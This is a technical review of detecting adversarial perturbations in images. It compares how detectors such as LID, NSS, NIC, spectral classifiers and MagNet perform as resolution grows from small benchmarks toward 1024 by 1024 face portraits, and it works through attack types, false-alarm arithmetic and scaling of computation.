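# Detecting adversarial examples in high-resolution images: computational and accuracy limits, from small benchmarks to 1024 by 1024 faces

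## Adversarial images, detectors and image size

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually imperceptibly, so that a model gives a wrong output. In an image, the alteration is a set of small changes to pixel values, called the perturbation. An adversarial-example detector is a program that checks images before they reach a model and flags suspicious ones. Researchers have built and tested most detectors on small images, often 32 by 32 pixels, but a portrait or phone photograph can be a thousand or more pixels on each side. Larger images take more computation to check, and a detector that works well on small images may be slow or unreliable on them, although some attacks are easier to detect in larger images.

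### Attacks on classifiers and on face recognisers

In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) define the attacker's task as follows. Given a classifier f and a clean image x, the attacker looks for an image x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the perturbation, and ε is its upper limit. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) also require that a person give both images the same label and that the two images lie close together in the features a person perceives. This rules out the trivial case of painting a cat over a dog. Nobody has an exact formula for human perception, so experimenters generally use pixel distances instead. The usual ones are the largest change to any single value (L∞), the square root of the summed squared changes (L2)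 and the number of changed pixels (L0).

A fixed-budget attack may change every pixel by up to epsilon, commonly 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. The best-known example, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within this limit and finds the small change to each pixel that would most increase the model's error. It takes a step in that direction, cuts any change larger than epsilon back to epsilon, and repeats. AutoAttack runs several strong attacks in turn under the same kind of limit. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image. DeepFool treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the image, steps to it by the shortest route, and repeats until the predicted label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum of a term for the size of the perturbation and a term that falls as the wrong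 class's score rises relative to the other classes' scores.

Good results against one kind of attack don't show that a detector will work against another. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested eight detectors on 32 by 32 images. One relies on natural-image statistics, and they had trained it on PGD images. It caught 93% of PGD attacks with a budget of 16 but only 50% of DeepFool attacks. Feature squeezing, which simplifies the image and compares the predictions before and after, caught 0.2% of the PGD attacks and 39% of the DeepFool attacks.

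A face recogniser turns each face into an embedding, a vector of numbers, instead of assigning it to one of a fixed list of classes. It accepts two photographs as the same person when their embeddings are closer together than a threshold. In an evasion attack, the attacker pushes the embedding away from that of their own enrolled photograph, so that the system fails to recognise them. In an impersonation attack, they pull it towards the embedding of a chosen victim. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, call the first of these "obfuscation" and use "evasion" for any attack on a model already in use. They also separate adversarial perturbations from spoofing, where someone holds up a printed photograph or wears a mask, and from digital manipulation such as face swapping, both of which need their own detectors.

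### What a detector takes in and puts out

A detector takes in an image and outputs a score. Many designs also take in the protected model's prediction or its activations, the intermediate values the model computes before its answer. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the image and can reject it or send it to a person. Purification instead rebuilds the image to remove a perturbation before the model classifies it, and need not determine whether the image was attacked.

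Reconstruction-based detectors rebuild the image with a generative model, a network trained to produce images like the clean ones. Such a model should reproduce ordinary content well and adversarial noise badly, so the detector compares the image with its reconstruction. MagNet, an early example, can measure either the error between the two images or the difference between the classifier's predictions for them.

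Perturbation-based detectors alter the input, for example by blurring it, rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and check whether the model's prediction stays the same. The model should still classify a clean photograph of a dog as a dog after a light blur, while an adversarial image often loses its false label. Detectors can also compare other measures, and *AEGIS* (2026) lists entropy and the variance of predictions across altered copies among those in use. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Detection by Latent Style Transformations*, alter a portrait's expression, reasoning that a slight smile does not change who somebody is. They make the edit with a generative model, so their method overlaps with the reconstruction family.

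The third family consists of classifiers trained to recognise perturbations. The developer attacks a set of images, labels the results as adversarial and the originals as clean, and fits a classifier to the pixels or to the protected model's activations. These detectors need example attacks to train on and may miss attacks unlike those examples. Detectors from the other two families often need only clean images.

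Other authors group detectors differently. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth group, distributional analysis, which measures how far an image's activations lie from those of clean training images. Aldahdooh and colleagues class several of these methods as supervised because they end in a classifier fitted to clean and adversarial examples. By that criterion, those methods belong in the third family.

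Every family of detectors needs a threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set theirs with a simple and common method. They scored clean images held back from training and, for each predicted class, set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so that about one clean image in twenty would exceed it. On fresh clean images, the detector's false alarm rates were between 5.1% and 5.6%. The method needs no adversarial images, but it works only as long as the clean images in use resemble those in the calibration set.

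### True positives, false alarms and rare attacks

The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it wrongly flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks in the detection rate, leaving out altered images that failed to fool the model. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

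AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image above a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC includes thresholds that nobody would use, a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be weak in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector reached 0.79 on small images against a PGD attacker who knew how it worked, but it caught only 21.5% of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 38.8% at 5%. Against a Carlini-Wagner-style attack, its AUROC was 0.65, but at a 5% false positive rate it caught only 2.7% of the attacks, so it flagged a larger share of clean images than of adversarial ones.

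A detector's precision, the share of flagged images that are truly adversarial, also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 image in 1,000 is adversarial and that a detector catches 90% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Among 100,000 images, it flags 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so its precision is under 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%.

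If the false positive rate were cut to 1% and detection stayed at 90%, the share of flags that are genuine attacks would rise to about 8%. For half of all flags to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.09%. Accuracy is also a poor guide, because with attacks this rare, a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. A 5% false positive rate is easier to tolerate when a flagged person only has to retake a photograph than when they are locked out of a bank account.

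### What a larger image costs

A colour image stores three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a 1024 by 1024 image holds 3,145,728 values. That is 1,024 times as many as a 32 by 32 image, 16 times as many as a 256 by 256 image, and about 84 times as many as the 112 by 112 crop that many face recognisers take as input.

How quickly computation grows with image size depends on the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image and does the same work at every position, so its computation and the memory for its activations grow in proportion to the number of pixels. Full self-attention, the central operation of many transformer networks, compares every patch of the image with every other patch, so its computation grows with the square of the number of pixels. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 256 by 256 image yields 256 patches and 65,536 comparisons, while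 a 1024 by 1024 image yields 4,096 patches and about 16.8 million comparisons. Going from 256 to 1024 pixels a side multiplies the computation for convolution by 16 and for full self-attention by 256.

These rules count operations, but running time can grow more slowly than the operation count on small images, which may not keep a graphics processor fully busy. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured 0.36 milliseconds per image on 32 by 32 pictures and 1.4 milliseconds on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pictures. If the STL-10 pictures were processed at full size, nine times as many pixels took about four times as long. Running time can't be assumed to grow this slowly at 1024 by 1024.

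The rules also describe only a single pass through a single network. A detector that compares predictions on ten altered copies of an image needs ten extra passes through the protected model, plus the work of making the copies. A reconstruction-based detector has to run a generative model, which may be much larger than the protected classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute earlier detectors' trouble with high-resolution images to the complexity of rebuilding and altering them.

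Aldahdooh and colleagues judge detectors by their training time, the extra parameters they store, and the delay they add to each decision. Image size affects these differently. A convolutional filter has the same number of weights at any image size, so storage can stay the same while the delay and working memory grow sixteenfold.

### The datasets, and what "high resolution" means

Research on detectors repeatedly uses five image collections. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. ImageNet has about 14 million photographs of varying size, often several hundred pixels on a side, which researchers usually shrink before use. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test for face recognition, has 13,233 images of 5,749 people, 4,069 of whom appear only once. CelebA-HQ contains celebrity portraits. Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), which NVIDIA created as a benchmark for image generators,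 contains 70,000 faces, aligned and cropped from photographs on Flickr. The file list for NVIDIA's StyleGAN generator, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, includes networks trained on CelebA-HQ and on FFHQ at 1024 by 1024 pixels.

| Dataset | Native size in pixels | Values per colour image | Size of a 1024 by 1024 image relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1,024 times |
| ImageNet | varies; often shrunk to 224 × 224 | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | about 21 times |
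| LFW | 250 × 250 | 187,500 | about 17 times |
| CelebA-HQ | 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | equal |
| FFHQ | 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | equal |

In research on adversarial detection, "high resolution" often means far less than 1024 pixels a side. Aldahdooh and colleagues use the phrase for ImageNet, and note that researchers shrink its pictures to 224, 299 or 384 pixels a side to suit the model and the available computing power. A 224 by 224 image has less than 5% as many pixels as a 1024 by 1024 one. Aldahdooh and colleagues' own experiments used images no larger than 64 by 64. Image sizes have grown little in more recent work. Kaul and colleagues include ImageNet but use CIFAR-10 by default, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far, writing in November 2026, used no images larger than 96 by 96. Wang and colleagues are an exception, listing 1024 by 1024 faces among their test images.

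Even a stated resolution of 1024 by 1024 needs checking, because it may describe only the native resolution, the size of the submitted image before any cropping or resizing. The attacker may have added the perturbation at a different size, and the detector and the protected model may each use another. If an experimenter shrinks an FFHQ portrait to 112 by 112 and then attacks it, the detector's input has only 37,632 values, so its measured speed and accuracy are results for small images.

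## How image size changes the traces an attack leaves

A larger image has more pixel values for an attacker to change and for a detector to check. Whether this helps the attacker or the detector more depends mainly on the kind of attack. In tests on faces of up to 128 by 128 pixels, fixed-budget attacks became much easier to detect as the images grew, while minimum-norm attacks remained hard to detect at every size.

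### Why a larger input can be easier to attack

A classifier's loss measures how wrong its answer is, and an attacker tries to raise it. The gradient of the loss, written g below, has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) uses this gradient to estimate how much harm a small perturbation can do. If the changes are small enough, the loss changes by about the sum of each gradient entry times the change to its pixel value. This is a first-order estimate, meaning that it ignores curvature.

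Suppose the attacker may change each of the image's d values by at most ε. The best choice is to add ε wherever the gradient entry is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative. Every term in the sum is then positive, and the loss rises by about

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The L1 norm of the gradient, ‖g‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Random noise of the same size does far less harm because its positive and negative terms mostly cancel.

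A single neuron connected to all d pixel values shows how the L1 norm of the gradient grows with image size. Developers usually draw a neuron's initial weights at random with a variance of about 1/d, so that its output stays in the same range however many inputs it has. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√d. The neuron's gradient entries are its weights, so the L1 norm is about d × 1/√d = √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d, but they had not allowed for the weights shrinking as the number of inputs rises.

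Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same square-root rule holds before training for a wide class of deep networks, including fully connected and convolutional networks that use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. A larger network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but its standard random initial weights are smaller by exactly enough to compensate, so the rule does not depend on the architecture. The proof does not cover residual networks, which have shortcuts around some layers.

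Going from 32 by 32 to 1024 by 1024 multiplies d by 1,024, whose square root is 32. By this rule, the same ε would raise an untrained network's loss about 32 times as much on the larger image, so an attacker could get the same rise with about one thirty-second of the change per pixel.

Extra pixels do not help an attacker when the limit is on the total L2 size of the perturbation. In the same theorem, the L2 norm of each class score's gradient does not depend on d, so a perturbation of fixed L2 size can move a class score about as far in a large image as in a small one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still describe networks as increasingly vulnerable to L2 attacks as d grows, because they let the L2 limit grow with √d to keep the average change per pixel constant.

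### Whether the effect survives training

The theorem covers networks with random weights, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Copying adds no detail, so the test changes the number of inputs without changing the content of the picture. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to attack, although their accuracy on clean images was the same at all four sizes.

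Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify attacked training images correctly, weakened the gradients' dependence on image size. Strong enough PGD attacks in training removed it, but accuracy on clean images began to fall at about that point. The gradients also remained larger on test images than on training images, and this gap grew with √d. A network can therefore look less sensitive on its training images than it will be in use.

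Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran another test on about 80,000 real photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, which they sorted into 12 classes and also shrank to smaller sizes. Networks were again more vulnerable on larger images. But adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, so shrinking the images was a poor substitute for better training.

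Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) argue in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation helped the square-root pattern persist after training in the earlier experiments. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using the mean and spread of each batch of training images. It makes training easier, but they found that it also made networks less robust. They removed it and used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, with a strength adjusted to the size of the input.

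One test used MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 handwritten digits, enlarged to 56, 84 and 112 pixels a side. Under attack, a linear classifier with adjusted weight decay was 98%, 96% and 100% as accurate at these sizes as at 28 pixels. Accuracy on clean digits fell by at most 1.3%.

A small network with two hidden layers gave a similar result. Without weight decay or batch normalisation, its accuracy under attack fell from 66.7% at 28 pixels to 53.2% at 56 and 47.6% at 84. With weight decay, accuracy under attack was 87.9% at both 56 and 84 pixels. Adding one layer of batch normalisation to the network without weight decay cut accuracy under attack to 22.9% at 28 pixels and 6.1% at 84.

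Galloway and colleagues conclude that there is "no inherent relationship" between input size and vulnerability. That seems right about what training can achieve, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own results with adversarial training point the same way. The two papers differ more on what must be given up to achieve it, and digits are an easy case in which to avoid giving anything up. The largest digit images held 12,544 values, about 1/250 of the number in a 1024 by 1024 colour portrait. It is still reasonable to expect larger inputs to be easier to attack when a network is trained in the ordinary way.

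### Attacking the same pictures at 32 and 384 pixels

Detectors built on neural networks can have the same weakness. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors that flag pictures from outside a model's training classes. The model was a large vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. It had been trained further on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the detector had to flag pictures from CIFAR-10, which has different classes.

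For each training class k, the detector computes the mean μ_k of the model's internal vectors, and it estimates one covariance matrix Σ, which describes their spread, for all classes together. It turns a new picture into a vector z and computes the Mahalanobis distance to each class,

(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k),

which counts a deviation as larger in directions where clean images vary little. The distance to the nearest class is the picture's score, and a high score marks an outsider. Fort's attack changed the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures in small steps to lower this score, with no pixel value moving by more than 1/255 of its range.

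The transformer took 384 by 384 inputs and CIFAR images are 32 by 32, so Fort could attack an image before or after enlarging it. An attack before enlargement could change 3,072 values, and an attack after it could change 442,368. The detector's AUROC was 0.980 without an attack, 0.931 with an attack before enlargement, and 0.413 with an attack after it. In the last case, attacked out-of-distribution images usually scored as more similar to the training images than unaltered CIFAR-100 test images did. A second version of the score subtracts the distance to a single distribution fitted to all the training images. Its AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.901 with an attack before enlargement and to 0.718 with an attack after it.

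Both attacks used the same model, pictures and limit per pixel, so this comparison is cleaner than one between datasets. The attacks differed in slightly more than the number of values the attacker could control, because enlarging a perturbation also smooths it. The attacker at 32 pixels therefore could not produce fine patterns at the transformer's own resolution. The experiment tests the effect of the attacker's freedom but not of added image detail, since the 384-pixel pictures contained no more detail than the originals. Real 384-pixel photographs might give different results.

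### Abnormally large class scores

An attack that can easily move a model's output may move it further than any clean image would. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019) describes a detector that is based on this idea and needs little computation. It uses logits, the class scores that a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Once the probability of the wrong class is almost 100%, further attack steps barely change it, but the logit can keep rising.

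For each class, the detector takes the winning logits of correctly classified training images and computes their upper quartile, Q₃, and interquartile range, IQR (the upper quartile minus the lower). It flags any image whose winning logit exceeds Q₃ + k × IQR. Ozbulak and colleagues chose k, between 2.2 and 4.9, so that the detector flagged no clean image in their training or test sets.

They then generated 500 adversarial examples per class, found the highest logit among them, and calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lay above the threshold. The share was 26% for 28 by 28 MNIST digits, 68% for CIFAR-10, 75% and 79% for two networks on 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures, and 89% for a third network at 299 by 299. The highest logits on ImageNet were about 200 times those on MNIST.

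These percentages are shares of a range of scores, so they do not mean that the detector would catch 89% of attacks. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes could produce an ordinary logit. The datasets and networks also changed with the image size. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker could cap the logit, and they propose the method only as a first filter before a stronger defence.

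### A toy model of the trace

A toy model shows when a perturbation should become easier to detect in the pixels themselves. Its noise level is invented, and no published detector works exactly this way. The model assumes that the detector can subtract the predictable content of an image, leaving a small residual at each of the d pixel values. On clean images, the residuals are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The detector sums the squares of the residuals.

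For clean images, this sum has a mean of ds² and a standard deviation of s²√(2d). A perturbation δ raises the mean by ‖δ‖², the sum of its squared changes. The signal-to-noise ratio is the rise in the mean divided by the clean standard deviation:

‖δ‖² / (s²√(2d)).

If an attack changes every value by exactly ε, then ‖δ‖² = dε² and the signal-to-noise ratio is (ε/s)²√(d/2). This ratio grows as √d because the signal grows as d and the noise only as √d. If the attacker instead keeps the total norm ‖δ‖ fixed as d increases, the signal stays the same while the noise still grows as √d, so the ratio falls as 1/√d.

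Suppose the clean residuals are four times as large as the attack (s = 4ε) and both attackers start with the same perturbation at 32 by 32.

| Image size | Pixel values | Ratio, fixed change per pixel | Ratio, fixed total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 4.90 | 1.22 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 9.80 | 0.61 |
| 256 × 256 | 196,608 | 19.6 | 0.31 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 78.4 | 0.077 |

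With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector would catch about 78% of attacks at a ratio of 2.45 and practically all of them at a ratio of 78. At a ratio of 0.077, it would catch just under 6%, barely more than its false alarm rate.

A minimum-norm attack should come closer to the fixed-total-norm column, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorem implies that, at initialisation, the L2 change needed to move a class score by a given amount does not depend on image size. But if the ε needed to fool the model falls as 1/√d, a fixed-budget attacker can get the same advantage by lowering ε to match, which also keeps the total norm constant.

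If the total norm stays fixed, going from 32 by 32 to 1024 by 1024 pixels would shrink a budget of 8 steps per value on the 0-to-255 scale to a quarter of a step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so the attacker would have to use another method, such as changing one value in sixteen by a full step. This keeps the same total norm but may fool the model less reliably.

The toy model leaves out two important properties of photographs. The first is that neighbouring pixels are correlated, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that the correlation increases with image size. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all the clean residuals within each 32 by 32 block of a 1024 by 1024 image are identical. The image then has only as many independent residuals as a 32 by 32 picture. The noise in the sum is 32 times as large as the model assumed, and the ratio for a fixed change per pixel falls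 from 78 to 2.45. A better detector could exploit the correlation, though, because in this case any difference between residuals within a block would reveal an attack.

The other omission is variation among clean images. A portrait with curly hair and a patterned shirt leaves larger residuals than one with a smooth background. If s² varies between images with a standard deviation of 20%, the clean sums vary by about 0.2ds², which grows as fast as the signal. With s = 4ε, the ratio for a fixed change per pixel then can't exceed about 0.31 at any image size. A detector that only adds up residual energy would therefore be of little use. A practical detector needs a feature that varies less among clean images or that separates the perturbation from ordinary texture.

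### How the Fourier-spectrum detector works

One possible place to find these traces is the image's frequency spectrum. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as shading across a cheek, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) proposed two detectors based on such spectra. One uses the image's magnitude spectrum, and the other adds the phase of the frequencies in the protected network's feature maps, the grids of activations that its layers produce.

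Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, used a version that relies on magnitudes alone. It treats each colour channel as an N by N grid X and applies the two-dimensional Fourier transform,

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (m, n). Each result F(l, k) is a complex number that describes one wave pattern across the image. Its magnitude, √(Re² + Im²), measures the strength of the pattern, and its phase gives the pattern's position. The detector keeps the magnitude and discards the phase. This is useful because the pixels that an attack changes most vary from image to image, while the frequencies it affects are more consistent.

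The detector then joins the magnitudes from the three colour channels into one list and passes it to a classifier. Lorenz and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on clean and attacked images. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the magnitudes, and a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. They call this version black-box because it needs only the image. Their white-box version also takes the spectra of feature maps from selected layers of the protected network. Using every layer of a large network would make the list far too long.

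The Fourier transform takes little computation even for large images. The computation grows roughly as N² log N, where N is the number of pixels a side, so going from 128 to 1024 multiplies it by about 90, only a little more than the 64-fold rise in the number of pixels. The number of magnitudes is a bigger concern, because a 1024 by 1024 image would produce more than three million. That is a lot for a detector to learn from with about 1,500 images per attack, the number Lorenz and colleagues used for CIFAR-10.

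### The same faces at 32, 64 and 128 pixels

Lorenz and colleagues used CelebA-HQ to test the effect of resolution. They shrank its 1024 by 1024 portraits to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side and trained a network to classify hair colour as brown, blonde, black or grey. The network reached 91% accuracy. They then attacked it with several methods, including PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner.

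The black-box random forest missed 30.67% of PGD images at 32 pixels, 4.67% at 64 and none at 128. For Carlini-Wagner, it missed 52.33%, 47.33% and 49.00%. Lorenz and colleagues do not list the false alarm rates needed to interpret these figures, but they do give the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of false alarms. For AutoAttack at 128 pixels, the detector missed no attacks and had an F1 score of 92.88%. If the test set held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, F1 = 2 / (2 + false positive rate), so the false positive rate was about 15%.

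The same calculation gives the other false positive rates. The published scores all correspond to whole numbers of errors among 300 clean and 300 attacked images, so the two classes are probably the same size, as assumed.

| Attack | 32 × 32: missed / false alarms | 64 × 64: missed / false alarms | 128 × 128: missed / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.7% / 31.7% | 4.7% / 12.7% | 0% / 3.7% |
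| AutoAttack | 21.7% / 32.7% | 5.7% / 28.7% | 0% / 15.3% |
| DeepFool | 52.0% / 46.7% | 55.0% / 46.3% | 46.7% / 48.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 52.3% / 48.3% | 47.3% / 54.3% | 49.0% / 51.0% |

For PGD and AutoAttack, both false positives and misses fell as the images grew, so the detector was separating clean from attacked images better, not just flagging more of them. But the 15% false positive rate for AutoAttack is high. If 1 image in 1,000 were adversarial, more than 99% of the flags would be false. With only 300 attacked images, a result of no misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%.

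Against Carlini-Wagner at 128 pixels, the detector flagged 51% of attacked images and 51% of clean ones, which is no better than chance. The toy model predicts that minimum-norm attacks become harder to detect as images grow, but these black-box results can't test that prediction because the detector was already at chance at 32 pixels. The results for PGD and AutoAttack agree with the model's other prediction.

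Using feature maps as well greatly improved detection of fixed-budget attacks. For minimum-norm attacks, it helped a little at 32 pixels, where the random forest's miss rate for Carlini-Wagner fell from 52% to 41%, but at 64 and 128 pixels detection was no better than chance. At 128 pixels, the white-box random forest separated clean faces from PGD and AutoAttack images without error but missed 51% of Carlini-Wagner images and 56% of DeepFool images.

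Increasing image size helped less consistently on ImageNet pictures shrunk to the same three sizes. The black-box random forest's miss rate for AutoAttack fell from 11.0% at 32 pixels to 4.3% at 64 and 0.7% at 128, but by the same calculation its false positive rate was 34%, 39% and 33%. For PGD, the false positive rate stayed at 36% at the two smaller sizes and fell to 17% at the largest. ImageNet pictures vary more than aligned portraits do, which may be why false positives were harder to reduce. With logistic regression, the detector missed no DeepFool images at 128 pixels, but its F1 score was 66.67%, the same as flagging every image would give.

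Lorenz and colleagues argue that AutoAttack with a budget of 8 steps is unrealistically strong, so a network's resistance to it is a poor guide to its resistance to practical attacks. They repeated the tests with other budgets and concluded that, even at the best setting, other attacks got past the detector more often. This is some evidence against the idea that a fixed-budget attacker can hide just by lowering ε, at least on small images.

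The largest images tested were 128 by 128, with 1/64 as many pixels as the original portraits, so these experiments can't settle what happens at larger sizes. Shrinking a portrait also changes its spectrum, because it squeezes eyelashes and strands of hair into fewer pixels and makes neighbouring pixels differ more. Part of the improvement from 32 to 128 pixels may come from neighbouring pixels in the clean faces becoming more alike. If so, the trend could continue until larger versions of the photograph contain no finer detail, though camera noise and file compression might interfere before then.

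### Older detectors on ImageNet

Earlier results on larger photographs were less encouraging. In a 2021 review, Aldahdooh and colleagues collected other researchers' ImageNet results for several detectors, and three of these show different problems.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours among other images. It estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance, and a logistic regression uses these estimates to separate clean from attacked images. On ImageNet, LID detected about 82% of attacks but also flagged about 14.5% of clean images. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute this to noise in ImageNet's photographs, which makes clean and adversarial images harder to tell apart.

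NSS detects attacks using natural scene statistics. It subtracts the local average brightness from each pixel, divides by the local contrast, and fits a bell-like curve to the resulting values. These values follow a regular distribution in ordinary photographs, which a perturbation can distort. A classifier trained on 18 features of the distribution caught 84% of attacks on ImageNet with 6.2% false alarms, but it had limited success against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

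NIC, or neural-network invariant checking, learns the activations that clean images produce in the protected network. It fits one model to each layer's activations and another to how consecutive layers respond together, then combines their outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues report that it performed well on ImageNet, but with 14.6% false alarms and 28% more running time on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. MagNet, which rebuilds images, also scaled badly and raised many false alarms.

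The table shows Aldahdooh and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, whose images are 64 by 64 pixels, alongside the results they collected for ImageNet. Their own results are averages over white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but not the detector.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32: caught / false alarms | Tiny ImageNet, 64 × 64: caught / false alarms | ImageNet, other researchers' tests: caught / false alarms |
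|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 67.1% / 10.0% | 45.9% / 8.1% | 82% / 14.5% |
| NSS | 47.9% / 6.6% | 44.8% / 21.9% | 84% / 6.2% |
| NIC | 78.7% / 10.1% | 100% / 10.1% | "performs well" / 14.6% |

These results show no steady effect of image size. LID did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on smaller or larger images, while NIC did better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The columns also differ in much more than resolution. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, the protected networks were different, and the ImageNet figures come from different sets of attacks.

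LID's performance on the two datasets depended on the attack, which its averages don't show. Against PGD with a budget of 8, it caught 94% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 91% on Tiny ImageNet, with under 3% false alarms on both. Against DeepFool, its detection rate fell from 64% on CIFAR-10 to 31% on Tiny ImageNet, while its false alarms rose from 6% to 18%. Lorenz and colleagues found the same split between fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, though here the change of dataset could also explain it.

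NSS mainly got worse at recognizing clean images. Its false positive rate more than tripled between CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute to noisy pictures in the training data. NIC requires a lot of computation because it trains models for every layer, and they left it out of one group of their tests because it was too complex to run.

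## Detectors that rebuild the image with autoencoders and GANs

The toy model of a perturbation's trace assumed that a detector could subtract the predictable content of an image and leave only a small residual. Reconstruction-based detectors try to do this with a generative model trained on clean images. They have two problems on large images: some run the model thousands of times per image, and a model that rebuilds fine detail accurately tends to rebuild the perturbation too.

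### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, use an autoencoder, a network whose encoder turns an image into an internal representation and whose decoder turns that representation back into an image. They train it only on clean images, minimising the difference between each image x and its reconstruction ae(x).

For a new image, MagNet computes the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖_p.

With p = 1, the error is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, while p = 2 gives large differences more weight. Meng and Chen set the threshold using held-out clean images, allowing false positive rates of 0.1% on MNIST digits and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

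A small perturbation may hardly change E(x), so MagNet can also compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. Let P be the class probabilities for x, Q those for ae(x), and M the average of the two. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P‖Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/M(i)).

It is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. A very confident classifier can give nearly 100% to the same class both times, which hides the change. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities, which makes differences among the less likely classes visible.

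If no score passes its threshold, MagNet sends the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the original, a step called purification. Meng and Chen's headline results combine purification with detection, counting a decision on an attacked image as correct if MagNet flags the image or the classifier labels its reconstruction correctly. Accuracy under ten attacks was at least 92% on MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The attackers in these tests did not know about MagNet, and *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) disputes its value against attackers who do.

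MagNet needs one pass through the autoencoder and, if it compares predictions, one extra pass through the classifier. Wang and colleagues list it among the defences limited by computation on high-resolution images, but the original autoencoder was tiny. The CIFAR-10 version has three layers of 3 by 3 filters, which take about 243 multiplications per pixel if the output is in colour. At that rate, a 1024 by 1024 image would need about 255 million multiplications, while ResNet-50 needs roughly 4 billion for a 224 by 224 image. Computation would be an obstacle only for a much larger autoencoder.

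### MagNet on more varied images

Aldahdooh and colleagues collected ImageNet results from other researchers in which MagNet scaled badly and raised many false alarms. In their own tests on smaller images, it also scaled badly but raised few false alarms. They used only the reconstruction error, without comparing predictions or purifying the image. On average, this detector caught 78.7% of white-box attacks on MNIST and 1.2% on Tiny ImageNet, with false positive rates below 1% on both.

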